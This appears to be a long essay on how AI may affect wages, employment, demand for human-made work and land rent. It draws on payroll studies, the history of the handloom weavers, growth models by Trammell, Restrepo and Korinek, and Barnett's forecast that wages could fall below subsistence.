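Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured how expert each task was by the words in its description, reasoning that specialized tasks need rare words. When a job's expertise requirement rose by one standard deviation, a measure of the typical difference between occupations, its wage rose by 18%. Wages fell in proportion when the requirement fell. Simply gaining or losing tasks, by contrast, moved wages and employment in the same direction.

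However, an average wage can rise without anyone getting a raise. Suppose half of 100 clerks earn $20 an hour and half earn $30. If the 32 lowest-paid jobs disappear, the average rises from $25 to about $27.35, although no remaining clerk earns more. Some of the accounting clerks' 39% wage gain may come from this kind of sorting, and the figure excludes people who left the occupation.

Whether a task counts as expert work also depends on who does it. Autor and Thompson give the example of basic coding, which may be routine for a senior software engineer but the main skill of a junior one. An AI system that writes simple code frees the senior engineer for harder work and removes the reason for hiring the junior. The framework also assumes that some hard tasks remain for people. Autor and Thompson consider a future in which machines outdo people even at expert tasks, where the cost of computing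 would cap the pay of both experts and novices, as in Restrepo's model.

### The handloom weavers

The English handloom weavers are the best-known example of workers who lost a trade to machines. Autor and Thompson quote the economic historian Joel Mokyr and his colleagues, who wrote that factories "quite rapidly wiped out" the weavers after 1815. Their pay collapsed quickly, but they stayed at their looms for decades.

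Historians estimate that a cotton handloom weaver earned about 20 shillings a week in 1806, 8 in 1820 and 6 around 1830. Yet there were about 240,000 weavers in both 1820 and 1830. Their number then halved by 1840 and fell to around 40,000 by 1850.

Most of the fall in hand weavers' pay came before machines did most of the weaving. Britain had about 14,000 power looms in 1820, roughly 100,000 in the early 1830s and 250,000 by 1850. Spinning machines had already made yarn cheap and weaving profitable, and a newcomer could learn to weave plain cotton cloth within weeks. Farm laborers, Irish migrants and discharged soldiers crowded into the trade, much as new workers later crowded into inventory jobs. The power loom then kept pay from recovering, because a merchant would not pay a cottage weaver much more than a factory charged for the same cloth.

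The weavers kept working because they already had the loom and the skill, and weaving paid a little more than the other work they could find. Many wove longer hours to make up for lower rates, which put even more cloth on the market.

The valuation formula implies that a 20-year-old weaver in 1806 who expected to earn 20 shillings a week for 40 years would have lost roughly half the present value of those earnings, assuming a 3% discount rate and pay that fell steadily between the estimates. Food and other goods became cheaper by 1830, which made up for some of the loss.

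Recovery came mostly to the next generation. Factory owners preferred women and adolescents to tend power looms, and few older men moved into the mills. The weavers' children found work in other growing trades or in the mills, where the power looms still needed people to tend them. Weavers of patterned cloth held on longer than those who made plain cotton, because early power looms could not weave complicated designs. Weavers petitioned for a legal minimum wage in the 1830s, but Parliament refused. Autor and Thompson note that working-class living standards took five decades to start rising. A weaver who was 20 in 1806 would have been 64 in 1850.

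### Young workers in exposed jobs

If AI is now doing something similar, payroll records should show it early. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly records from ADP, a company that runs payroll for American employers. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could speed up or take over, and tracks employment in each group from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

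Since 2022, employment among 22-to-25-year-olds has fallen about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grown about 10% in the other three. The exposed jobs therefore employ 19% fewer young people than they would if they had kept pace (89 instead of 110 for every 100 in 2022). The same calculation on data up to July 2025 gave 15%. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers. Total employment in the sample grew 6%, and it grew 4% even in the most exposed group, so the data show no sign of general job losses from AI.

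Employers mostly adjusted by hiring fewer young people. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and this drop was at least as large in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. Base pay barely changed, although the records omit bonuses and stock, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs. AI may therefore reduce a new graduate's chance of getting a first job in the field more than it reduces the salary. If one in five graduates in the earlier example never earned the extra $30,000, the average degree would take about seven years to pay for itself instead of five and a half. Those graduates would each lose the whole $150,000, with no investor to share the loss.

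How people use AI also matters. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted requests to Anthropic's model Claude by whether the person handed over a task or worked alongside the AI. Young people's employment fell most where people mainly handed tasks over, and was flat or rising where they worked with the AI. Experienced workers did better in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice. Young workers did worse in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which textbooks and degree courses teach.

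Education is also the main difficulty for the study. Graduates work mostly in exposed occupations, so a slump in graduate hiring for any reason would look like an effect of AI. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation shrinks the gap between the most and least exposed groups from 18 percentage points to 9. In the study's other sample, the gap shrinks to 6 points and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. According to the study, the adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, since AI is best at what formal education teaches. But in occupations where over 70% of workers have degrees, employment declined at both higher and lower exposure with only small differences, which makes it harder to attribute the whole decline in graduate jobs to AI.

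The timing is also disputed. Occupations exposed to AI boomed relative to others early in the pandemic, then began losing ground before ChatGPT existed. By one estimate, they have fallen about 30 points relative to other occupations since mid-2020, of which 13 only undid the boom. The other 17 took them below their pre-pandemic position. Most of that further fall came after interest rates had peaked, which counts against the explanation that high rates stopped the hiring. Lambert and Schindler find that the spread of remote work accounts for much of the pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as the available data allowed and still found a link with AI exposure.

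The sample may also exaggerate the effect, because ADP's clients are larger than the average firm. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13 points in the payroll data but only about 2 in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) traces the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration. Government administrative records do show a similar pattern by age and industry. Young people in exposed jobs have probably fallen behind, but the 19% figure is for ADP's clients, and nobody has yet established how much of it is due to AI.

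### Firms that buy AI and keep hiring

Another weakness of exposure scores is that they rate every firm in an occupation the same, whether or not the firm uses AI. Ramp, a company that processes corporate card payments and bills, can see which of its customers pay AI companies. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, matched these payments to employment records that Revelio Labs compiles from online professional profiles, for 21,559 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three consecutive months, and compared adopters with similar firms that adopted later.

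In the two years after adoption, the third of adopters that spent the most on AI per employee had 10.2% more staff overall than the comparison firms and 12% more entry-level staff. The other adopters showed no significant change. This is evidence against the idea that firms buy AI mainly to cut staff, but it doesn't show that AI caused the hiring. Adopters were already larger, more technical and faster-growing, and the gains were concentrated in the information sector. A startup that has just raised money, for example, may buy AI subscriptions and hire graduates in the same quarter. Comparing it with later adopters helps only if they didn't wait for a similar reason, such as not having raised money yet. Successful firms may also take customers from rivals, which then hire less.

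A much broader study had a different result on who gets the new jobs. Bharat Chandar, a co-author of the payroll study, and Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London analyzed 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. According to Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026), they also found that companies using AI added more jobs than other companies, but that over five years their number of senior employees rose 6.7% while their number of junior employees fell 3%.

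The studies may conflict partly because they sampled different firms. Kharazian and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably leans toward technology-minded firms, which may want juniors who are good with AI. The wider sample is a better guide for a typical graduate, though its firms also chose whether to adopt AI.

### What the unemployment rate leaves out

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, which is low by historical standards. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the rate fell by a tenth of a point that month, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs, because about 178,000 people left the labor force. The labor force shrank by a million over the year. People who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed, and neither do graduates who take jobs in cafés. Hourly wages rose 3% over the year while prices rose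 3.7%, so the average hour of work bought slightly less.

Economists interpret the same report differently. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong", arguing that employers cannot add jobs because nearly everyone who wants one has one. But wages are trailing inflation, which would be unusual in such a shortage. Retirement and lower immigration could also shrink the labor force without AI. The national figures are consistent with the payroll study because they show no mass displacement and are too coarse to reveal whether a small group is in trouble.

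Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample. Another small group looks vulnerable because its members would find it hard to change jobs. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) scored 300 occupations, covering about 92% of the workforce, on characteristics that help people move to a new job. Of the 34.7 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 23.9 million are in occupations that score above the median. Another 3.3 million, or 2.5% of the workers covered, have high exposure and little capacity to adapt, mostly in clerical, administrative support and assistance jobs.

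Exposed workers are therefore often among those better able to cope, and exposure need not lead to job loss. But the index averages over each occupation, so a 45-year-old programmer and a 23-year-old one get the same score, although the payroll data suggest that employers treat them very differently. The index also describes how well people could move to other work if they lost their jobs. If AI learned many kinds of office work at once, skills that transfer easily between office jobs would lead mostly to other exposed jobs.

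### Whether checking the machine's work will pay

Some economists expect judgment to become the skill worth having. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that AI is making work very cheap to produce, while people still need time to check it. As machines produce more, a shortage of trustworthy checking would limit how much of the output people can use. Pay would shift toward people who can verify results and accept liability for them. Skilled work that is easy to measure would lose its pay premium, even if it required prestigious training. The paper notes that AI first caught on for chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds.

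Jason Furman's experience fits part of this account. He chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama and had been a junior staffer there under President Clinton. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that AI directed by senior people could now do 95% of the junior job, and that about ten people with AI could do most of what the council's staff of 35 once did. But he attributes the difference between the two jobs to their mix of tasks. The chair spends the day in meetings, briefing the president and testifying to Congress, while juniors, and even some senior economists, write analyses on a computer. Experience alone would not protect a senior economist who mostly writes analyses. The skill that keeps its value here seems to be dealing with people in person, more than judging whether an analysis is right.

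Checking AI's work may also employ few people, even if it pays well. Suppose a report takes ten hours to write and one hour to check, and ten analysts write 40 reports a week. Once AI writes the reports, one analyst can check all 40. Clients would have to order ten times as many reports to keep the whole team busy. The remaining analyst might earn more, like the accounting clerks, while the other nine look for different work.

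The price of a check also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If one AI report in 50 contains an error that would cost the client $5,000, a perfect check is worth at most $100 on average. If the rate falls to one in 500, the check is worth at most $10. Catalini and colleagues would answer that people will give better systems longer and riskier tasks, so each remaining error will cost more. The value of human checking therefore depends on whether the stakes rise faster than the error rate falls. It also depends on whether machines can do the checking, as test software already does for much computer code.

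Catalini and colleagues raise several of these difficulties themselves. They expect AI systems that plan and learn to take over some of the judgment that other economists reserve for people. Experts speed this up when they record how they make decisions, because the records become training data for their replacements. Each expert may still gain by doing it, since a colleague would probably supply the data otherwise, a problem the paper calls the "Codifier's Curse". Catalini and colleagues also warn that using AI to check AI can create false confidence, because similar systems may miss the same errors. That gives careful buyers a reason to keep paying people to check the work, but buyers who cannot tell a good check from a bad one may still rely on AI.

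Their warning about training matters most for someone choosing a degree. People learn to judge work by doing a lot of it, and firms are cutting back on the junior jobs in which they learn. Any one firm has little reason to keep those jobs for training, because a trained employee can leave for a rival. Today's experts could then become scarcer and better paid for a while, which would benefit a 50-year-old who already has the experience, but a 22-year-old would need a new way to gain it. Catalini and colleagues suggest that practice in AI simulations could provide one and shorten the time to mastery. If it did, experts would become easier to replace, and their extra pay for experience would shrink.

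## Will work that people want done by a person keep its price?

Better AI lowers the price of a skill when buyers care only about the result. A human-intrinsic good is a good or service that buyers want partly because a person provides it. For example, people go to concerts partly to watch other people play, so a machine that made the same sounds would be offering a different product. Restrepo's model excludes such goods in the long run, because he assumes that enough compute can make up for the missing human touch. If he is wrong, the cost of running a machine does not cap the price of this work, and the ability to do it is an asset whose value better AI would not wipe out.

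### The relational sector

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago who directs AGI economics at Google DeepMind, argues in *What will be scarce?* that spending will move toward work people want done by a person as AI makes everything else cheap. He uses the term "relational sector" for work in which the human is part of what the buyer pays for, such as that of performers, tailors, nurses, teachers and therapists. A job can belong to this sector even if machines do most of its tasks. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas gave the example of a doctor who leaves everything to AI except delivering the diagnosis and supporting the patient. The job counts as relational if patients would pay more to have a person do those two things.

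Imas starts with farming. In 1900 about 40% of American workers farmed, and now fewer than 2% do, although Americans eat more. Machines made food cheap, people could eat only so much, and they spent the savings on other things. *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2020) models shifts of this kind and fits the model to household data from the United States and India and to postwar data for 39 countries. Imas cites its estimate that more than 75% of the change came from people getting richer and wanting different things, and the rest from changes in relative prices.

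AI could make most goods cheaper, as tractors did with food. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and the ratio was larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. If AI raised real incomes, more households could spend as the rich do now. Imas also suggests that higher incomes would not satisfy these wants, because people compare what they have with what others have. In his experiments with Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that a random group of others could not have it.

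Imas accepts that labor's share of income may fall, and claims only that relational work will remain a substantial part of the economy. He notes that education, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million Americans, roughly three workers in ten. These jobs are weaker evidence than they seem. Hospitals, for example, employ nurses because no machine can do all of a nurse's work, so we can infer little from nurses' pay about how much more patients would pay for a human nurse if a robot were just as good. Imas told Patel that "we don't have any data" on how demand would respond.

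### How a mild preference could raise the labor share

Phil Trammell shows in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for the research group Forethought, that the preference for human work need not be strong. Suppose people's well-being, which economists call utility, is

u(K, L) = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods per person and L the quantity of human-provided ones. Machines alone can bring someone almost to 10, and human services can add at most 1 more. Each extra unit of either kind adds less than the one before.

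In a competitive market, prices are proportional to what one more unit adds. That is 10e^−K for machine goods and e^−L for human ones, so labor's share of spending is

labor share = L·e^−L / (L·e^−L + 10K·e^−K)

The supply of human work is limited, so L stays at one unit per person. If K is 5, the last unit of machine goods adds about 0.067, and all five units are worth 0.337 at that price. The unit of human work is worth 0.368, or 52% of the total.

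| Machine goods per person | Machine goods that one unit of human work trades for | Labor share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 12% |
| 5 | 5.5 | 52% |
| 10 | 810 | 99% |

The labor share rises because the price of machine goods falls faster than their quantity grows. When K doubles from 5 to 10, the price of a unit falls by more than 99%, so total spending on machine goods shrinks. People then spend almost all their income on one another's services.

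Human work is also a luxury in this example. At the prices when K is 5, someone with less than about 38% of the average budget buys no human services, while someone with a very large budget spends about five-sixths of it on them.

Standard growth models leave out both effects. They usually treat everything the economy makes as a single good, which people can either consume or turn into machines at a fixed rate. Labor then keeps its share of income only if people remain essential to production in general, including the production of machines. A taste for human singers does not meet that condition, because people generally don't mind if robots build the machines. The models also tend to assume that rich and poor people divide their budgets in the same proportions, which rules out luxuries.

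Trammell suggests modeling consumption and machine-building separately. Suppose each robot can build one new robot a year, half of all robots do this, and a tenth of all robots wear out each year. The stock of robots then grows 40% a year without human help. The supply of machine goods to consumers would double from 5 units to 10 in about two years, and the share of consumer spending that goes to people would rise from 52% to 99%.

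### What else could absorb the money

Trammell nevertheless expects the labor share to approach zero in the long run, because the real economy has many goods that his example leaves out. Some of them, such as natural beaches, historical artifacts and patented products, will stay as scarce as human work. Today the whole American arts, entertainment and recreation sector makes up 1.1% of GDP, and its wages less than 0.6%. Mining makes up 1.2%, so human performance does not start with a larger share of GDP than other scarce things.

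Contests could also absorb capital without limit. A company in a lawsuit cares how its legal team compares with the other side's. If both sides double their spending, neither gains, but neither can cut back alone without falling behind. When only relative spending matters, doubling the supply of legal services halves the price of each unit, and legal services keep the same share of the economy. Spending on lawsuits may eventually level off, since at some point more argument cannot improve a weak case. Military spending may not, because if the side with the larger force almost always wins, each side has reason to keep adding machines, and the military share of the economy can keep rising.

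A single want that can never be satisfied could reverse the result in the table. Trammell's example is a philanthropist who can turn machines into happy artificial minds and cares about each new one as much as the last. If everyone had an outlet like this, and it always added 0.1 per unit of machine goods, the price of machine goods could never fall below 0.1. The labor share would peak at about 44%, then fall to 27% at 10 units of machine goods per person and below 4% at 100. Longer life and research into new products might have a similar effect.

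New products are probably the most common outlet for extra wealth. The share of spending that goes to singers is still close to zero, because people invented cars and phones. A Mongolian economist in the year 1000 could have predicted otherwise, reasoning that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their wealth on singers. Coca-Cola's original drink is famous and its owner controls the supply, but its share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today as rivals multiplied. Trammell also cites a study by Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer Americans do spend a larger share of their budgets on labor-intensive goods. Labor's share of national income fell anyway, because companies kept finding new uses for capital.

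Imas replies that the historical evidence comes mostly from a period when cheap factory goods replaced handmade ones for people who were still short of basic things. Once basic goods cost almost nothing, spending may shift back toward work done by people, as it does among billionaires now. Trammell answers in a comment on the essay that today's billionaires can choose only among today's products. The spending of a medieval lord with 40 times the average income would have been a poor guide to how an American on $40,000 spends money now. I find Trammell more convincing about the very long run, but a worker's career lasts only a few decades, and new products take time to draw spending away from human work.

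### The cost of an hour

Even a free concert takes up an evening. Trammell builds this into a second formula:

u(K, L) = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^−K) + L

Here L is the fraction of a person's time spent on human-provided goods, and N is the quality of what machines offer. An hour with a human performer is always worth 1, while an hour of machine entertainment is worth N(1 − e^−K). If N is 1.5 and K is 1, the machine hour is worth 0.95, so the person spends all their time on human performances. If K rises to 2, the machine hour is worth 1.30, and the person stops going to human performances even if tickets are free.

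In the first formula, plentiful machine goods raise the relative price of a singer's performance. In the second, they can reduce that price to zero, even if the singer is as good as ever and no robot has copied the performance. Trammell points out that many people already prefer a driverless taxi and would not ride with a human driver even for free. Human-cooked meals likewise compete with machine-made meals for a limited appetite, and handmade furniture competes with machine-made furniture for limited space in the house.

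The formula exaggerates how complete the switch would be. In it, every hour with a human performer is worth the same, so a person gives human performers either all their time or none. Someone who enjoyed the first concert of the year more than the twentieth would still go to a few. The argument is also weaker for lonely or sick people who mainly want company, since a better film does not replace a visitor. It would apply fully if they came to accept a machine's company.

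### What people pay for a human maker

Experimental evidence is mixed on whether buyers will pay extra for human work. In auctions run by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid on art prints after reading how much AI had contributed. When bidders learned that a print was the only copy, its value rose 44% if it was human-made and 21% if it was AI-made. Bidders seemed to treat AI art as reproducible even when only one copy existed. The result supports a premium for unique objects, but nurses and teachers don't sell anything comparable to the only copy of a print.

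People also rate creative work lower when they think AI made it, but in *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, this penalty shrank considerably when participants did not compare human and AI art directly. A person who sees a single picture may hardly think about who made it.

Ratings may also fail to predict spending. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 Americans the same short story, written by GPT-4 in the style of the novelist Jason Brown. Half of the readers believed Brown had written it, and the others knew it was AI. Halfway through, readers were asked how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to see the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. The AI label lowered ratings by 0.28 standard deviations, but the amount readers would pay differed by only 0.2 cents and the time they would work by about two seconds. Even the more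 than one-third of participants who said they would pay more for human writing offered about the same under either label. Readers may have already been absorbed in the plot by then, and the label might have mattered more when they were choosing what to read.

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) created a small market where players could pay up to $1 for about a minute with an improved version of a simple computer game. Some of the designers were ordinary participants who gave an AI coding agent three rounds of instructions. Others were professionals from creative industries. An AI also designed games alone, with a single prompt and no chance to test the result. In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human ones. The professionals' games also sold for less than the AI's.

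Half the buyers in that study knew which games a person had designed. Across the two studies with buyers, the AI's games fetched 6.8 cents more than the professionals' when buyers did not know who had designed them and 6.0 cents more when they did. Chance could easily explain the 0.8-cent difference. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer did not help the professionals' games either. The professionals had expected their games to fetch 17 cents more than the AI's. Workers who overestimate the premium for human work would have little reason to retrain, and like the owner of a stranded asset, they would be surprised by their loss.

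This is the best evidence against a general premium, but it covers a weak form of human work, because the human designers all used an AI to write the code and the label mentioned it. McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, report that even slight AI involvement sharply reduced bids in the art auctions. If game buyers react the same way, the disclosed AI use may have removed the premium from the "human" games. Conlon and Schwardmann also warn that their findings may not extend to books and music, where a few stars dominate, or to buyers who know the maker.

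Personal care is closer to what most relational workers sell, and preferences there appear to change with experience. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI. In two of the experiments, the researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute chat with one or the other. Participants rated AI support above human support only if they had chosen AI. But talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one next time, whatever they had first preferred. In a separate 28-day study with 981 people, daily conversations with an AI shifted preferences away from humans when the topics were personal. The human listeners were strangers, so therapists might more easily keep clients they have seen for years, but today's demand for human listeners may not last.

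### Proving that a person did the work

A premium for human work requires buyers to know whether a person made it. In the game market, buyers who did not know a game's origin put the chance of a human designer at 59.3% for AI games and 58.2% for human ones. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyzes an online test from late 2024 in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human or an AI. The median score was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. People were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human if it was their favorite. Even among those most hostile to AI art, 47% picked an AI-made favorite, and many believed that a person had made it. Without reliable labels, people may reward AI work when they mean to reward human artists.

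Fakes can then drive out the real thing. Suppose buyers would pay $100 for a bowl that a potter shaped by hand and $20 for an identical one from a machine. If half the bowls sold as handmade are fakes and nobody can tell them apart, a careful buyer offers at most $60. A potter who needs $80 to cover costs stops selling. The share of fakes then rises, and the price falls toward $20.

McGurk and Khachaturov propose a system for verifying human work, and argue that governments should treat it as infrastructure for workers rather than as a luxury label. They distinguish three kinds of human involvement: a relationship, as in therapy; origin, as in handmade ceramics; and responsibility, as when a licensed engineer answers for a design. Detecting AI output would not be enough, partly because detection is unreliable. Most work will also mix human and machine effort, so the system would have to record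 what the person contributed. A digital credential can list the edits made to a file and any use of AI without showing whether a person's judgment mattered to the result.

Under the proposal, records would show who made the final decision and who bears the liability. Workers could prove their role without constant monitoring and take their records with them when they leave a platform. Auditors would check any system that scored workers on how human their work seemed. These protections matter because a company that controls the certificates could keep most of the premium for itself.

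Physical presence and responsibility are the easiest to verify, since a patient can see the nurse and a regulator can check a license. Verification is hardest for work that buyers receive through a screen, such as music, illustration and remote therapy. Even a perfect certificate would not have raised the price of the games in Conlon and Schwardmann's market, because buyers already knew which ones a person had designed and paid no more for them.

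### Who would earn the premium

A high labor share does not guarantee a good wage for most people. In an economy of 1,000 workers with a total income of $100 million, half of it from work, each worker earns $50,000 if they split the labor income equally. If ten star performers take $45 million of it, the other 990 earn an average of about $5,000, though the labor share is still 50%. Trammell notes that a few top entertainers could keep the national labor share up while everyone else's share of income kept falling.

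Earnings become more concentrated when one person can serve more buyers. Millions of people can watch a footballer at once, but a nurse can care for only a few patients. A high typical wage therefore depends much more on care, teaching and hospitality than on the arts. Imas emphasizes the desire for things that others want and cannot have. This desire may favor stars, since few people compete for tickets to see an unknown singer.

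Ordinary relational workers would also face competition from people whose jobs had disappeared, much as farm laborers and discharged soldiers crowded into handloom weaving. Under Trammell's first formula, if the supply of human services rose from 0.3 units per person to 1, each unit would be worth roughly half as much as before, unless machine goods also became more plentiful.

McGurk and Khachaturov expect that verified human work could command high prices while employing few people. Many of the best customers would be people who got rich by owning AI infrastructure. Care work falls disproportionately to women, migrants and people on low incomes, who have been underpaid for it even though no machine could replace them. They may also be the least able to pay for certification.

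## Does land gain value, and who would gain with it?

Farms, houses and data centers all need land, which economists call a fixed factor because investment can add little to its supply. If machines make the other inputs more abundant, the owners of land may be able to charge more for it. Workers who own no land could then face both lower pay and higher prices for housing and food.

### Why some farmland earns rent

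In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), Ricardo defined rent as what a farmer pays for "the original and indestructible powers of the soil". He compared two neighboring farms of the same size and fertility, one of which has buildings, drains and fences. The tenant of the improved farm pays more, but the difference is a return on the landlord's spending, and another landlord could earn it by making the same improvements. Nobody can add naturally fertile soil in that way, so the income from it lasts.

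Ricardo then explained what sets the amount of rent. Suppose the same work and equipment produce 100 quarters of grain (an old unit of volume) on the best land, 90 on the next grade and 80 on the poorest. While the population is small, people farm only the best land, and nobody pays rent because there is plenty of it. Once the population grows and some farmers have to use the second grade, a farmer does equally well paying 10 quarters for a plot of the best land or farming the second grade for free, so the best land earns a rent of 10. When farmers have to use the poorest land too, the rent rises to 20 on the best land and 10 on the second grade.

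As a population grows, rent rises because additional workers have to use worse land or crowd onto the same fields, where each adds less than the one before. Landlords do nothing to earn this increase. Machines that do farm, factory or office work would also need land, so they could raise rent in the same way.

### Nine machines for every worker

Suppose an economy's output is

output = land^0.3 × labor^0.7

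In a competitive market, the exponents are the shares of income, so landowners receive 30% of output and workers 70%. With one unit of land and one unit of human labor, output is 1, the wage is 0.70 and the rent is 0.30. If AI adds nine units of labor that are exactly as good as the human one, output rises to about 5.0. Labor still receives 70% of it, but ten units share that income, so each earns 0.35. Land rent rises to 1.50.

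| Units of labor, human and machine | Output | Human wage | Land rent | Plots that one wage can rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.35 | 1.50 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.18 | 7.5 | 0.023 |
| 1,000 | 126 | 0.09 | 38 | 0.0023 |

The income of a worker who owns an average plot rises from 1.00 to 1.85, while a worker without land loses half of theirs. A worker would need to own 29% of an average plot to break even. Machine owners receive the remaining 3.16, the largest share.

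Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, show that landowners gain at workers' expense. The owner of the first small addition of machine labor earns what it adds to output. The addition also lowers total wages and raises the income of land by the same amount. In the example, adding a hundredth of a unit of machine labor produces 0.007 more output, which goes to the machine's owner, and moves 0.0021 from workers to landowners. Governments could tax the landowners' gain without reducing the supply of land.

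The 30% share is far higher than today's. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Patel, says that owners of natural resources, including land, receive at most about 5% of world income. With exponents of 0.05 for land and 0.95 for labor, nine extra units of machine labor would cut the wage by only 11%. Halving the wage would take about a million units of labor in total, instead of ten.

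That calculation assumes that land's share stays at 5% as the economy grows. If machines and buildings can't easily replace land, its share rises as they multiply. Korinek and Stiglitz expect inventors to respond by looking mainly for ways to get more out of each acre, and the pace of those inventions would eventually determine how fast the economy could grow.

### Could wages fall below subsistence?

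The best-known version of this argument is *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025), published by the research organization Epoch AI. Barnett put the chance that human wages will fall below what a person needs to survive at about 1 in 3 before 2045 and 2 in 3 before 2125.

His reasoning starts by imagining a second Earth. Copying every worker, tool and field would double output and leave wages unchanged. If everything except the land were copied, output would less than double, and each worker would add less than before. Before the Industrial Revolution, growing populations pushed wages down to subsistence in this way. Wages could not stay below that level for long, because people died and labor became scarcer. Machine workers would remove that floor. They need only hardware and electricity, so their numbers could keep growing even after wages fell too low to feed a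 person.

The last column of the table shows why food matters so much. With ten units of labor, the wage buys half as many goods in general but only a tenth as much land. For a person who spends most of their pay on food and shelter, the loss is closer to the land figure.

Whether machines could outbid people for farmland depends on how much land a machine worker needs. An acre of solar panels produces about 45 kilowatts on average over the year, enough to run about 32 H100 chips. By Restrepo's low estimate of the brain's computing power, ten of those chips match one brain, so the acre could power three machine workers day and night. An acre of average cropland feeds roughly two people. By the high estimate, a single machine worker would need a thousand chips and about 30 acres of panels, far more land than a person needs. More efficient chips would reduce the machines' needs in either case.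 Solar panels also work in deserts where nothing grows, so machines could expand for a long time before they competed for fields.

Better technology could also keep wages up. In the example with a 30% land share, a tenfold increase in labor leaves the wage unchanged if inventions double what the same inputs can produce. If machine labor grew 20% a year, productivity would have to grow about 5.6% a year to keep up, several times the usual rate in rich countries. With a 5% land share, 0.9% a year would be enough. AI that does research might raise productivity much faster than that, as in the second version of Restrepo's model.

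Barnett accepts this and thinks wages could rise for many years after AGI. He expects them to fall eventually because technology has physical limits. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Growth therefore has to end at some point, but this is little evidence about whether it ends by 2125. The nearer-term forecast depends more on a possible shortage of physical equipment. The United States would struggle to double its railroads, whereas the world's compute doubles every few years, so machine workers could multiply faster than the tracks, factories and other equipment they need. AI that builds infrastructure quickly would ease that shortage.

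In a post on how full automation would affect wages, Trammell finds that they reliably fall only if machines are very close substitutes for people and output grows less than in proportion when labor and capital grow together. He thinks the second condition holds only weakly for now, because resources earn such a small share of today's income. Barnett replied in the comments that he had named almost the same conditions, but that he finds them fairly plausible.

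Trammell also describes how wages could fall without a shortage of land. If machines that work alone improve much faster than tools that help people, investors move their money into the machines, which leaves workers with worse equipment.

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) still expect wages to collapse, potentially below subsistence, and give no new probabilities. The earlier article was about wages and only briefly noted at the end that people could live well on investments, welfare and charity. The three now argue at length that income from property and the state would leave most people much better off. They acknowledge that people who own almost nothing could starve, but consider this unlikely in rich democracies. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial reason to present full automation as good news.

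### What machines cannot make more of

Land is one of several inputs that could become more important. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, separates things that an automated economy can reproduce from those it cannot. A leading Nvidia chip cost around $60,000 when he wrote, partly because few factories could make it, but he was certain that the same computing power would be much cheaper within a few years. Robots would also become cheaper. The supply of land, energy and raw materials such as rare earths is harder to expand, and an original artwork such as the *Mona Lisa* cannot be reproduced. Patents and copyrights are scarce only because the law restricts copying.

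Korinek also points out that AI would not make everything cheap, because prices are relative. If computers, robots and human labor become cheaper relative to housing, energy and food, an hour's wage buys less housing, energy and food. A wage earner could then pay almost nothing for gadgets but spend most of each month's pay on rent.

Some of these limits can loosen. High land prices encourage people to build upward, which creates more useful space on the same land. Fusion power could supply more energy, and machines might eventually settle beyond Earth.

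### House prices since 1870

*No Price Like Home*, by Knoll, Schularick and Steger, tracks house prices in 14 advanced economies from 1870 to 2012. After inflation, prices stayed roughly constant until the middle of the twentieth century, even though these countries became far richer, and then rose strongly. Rising land prices account for about 80% of the increase since the Second World War, and construction costs explain much less.

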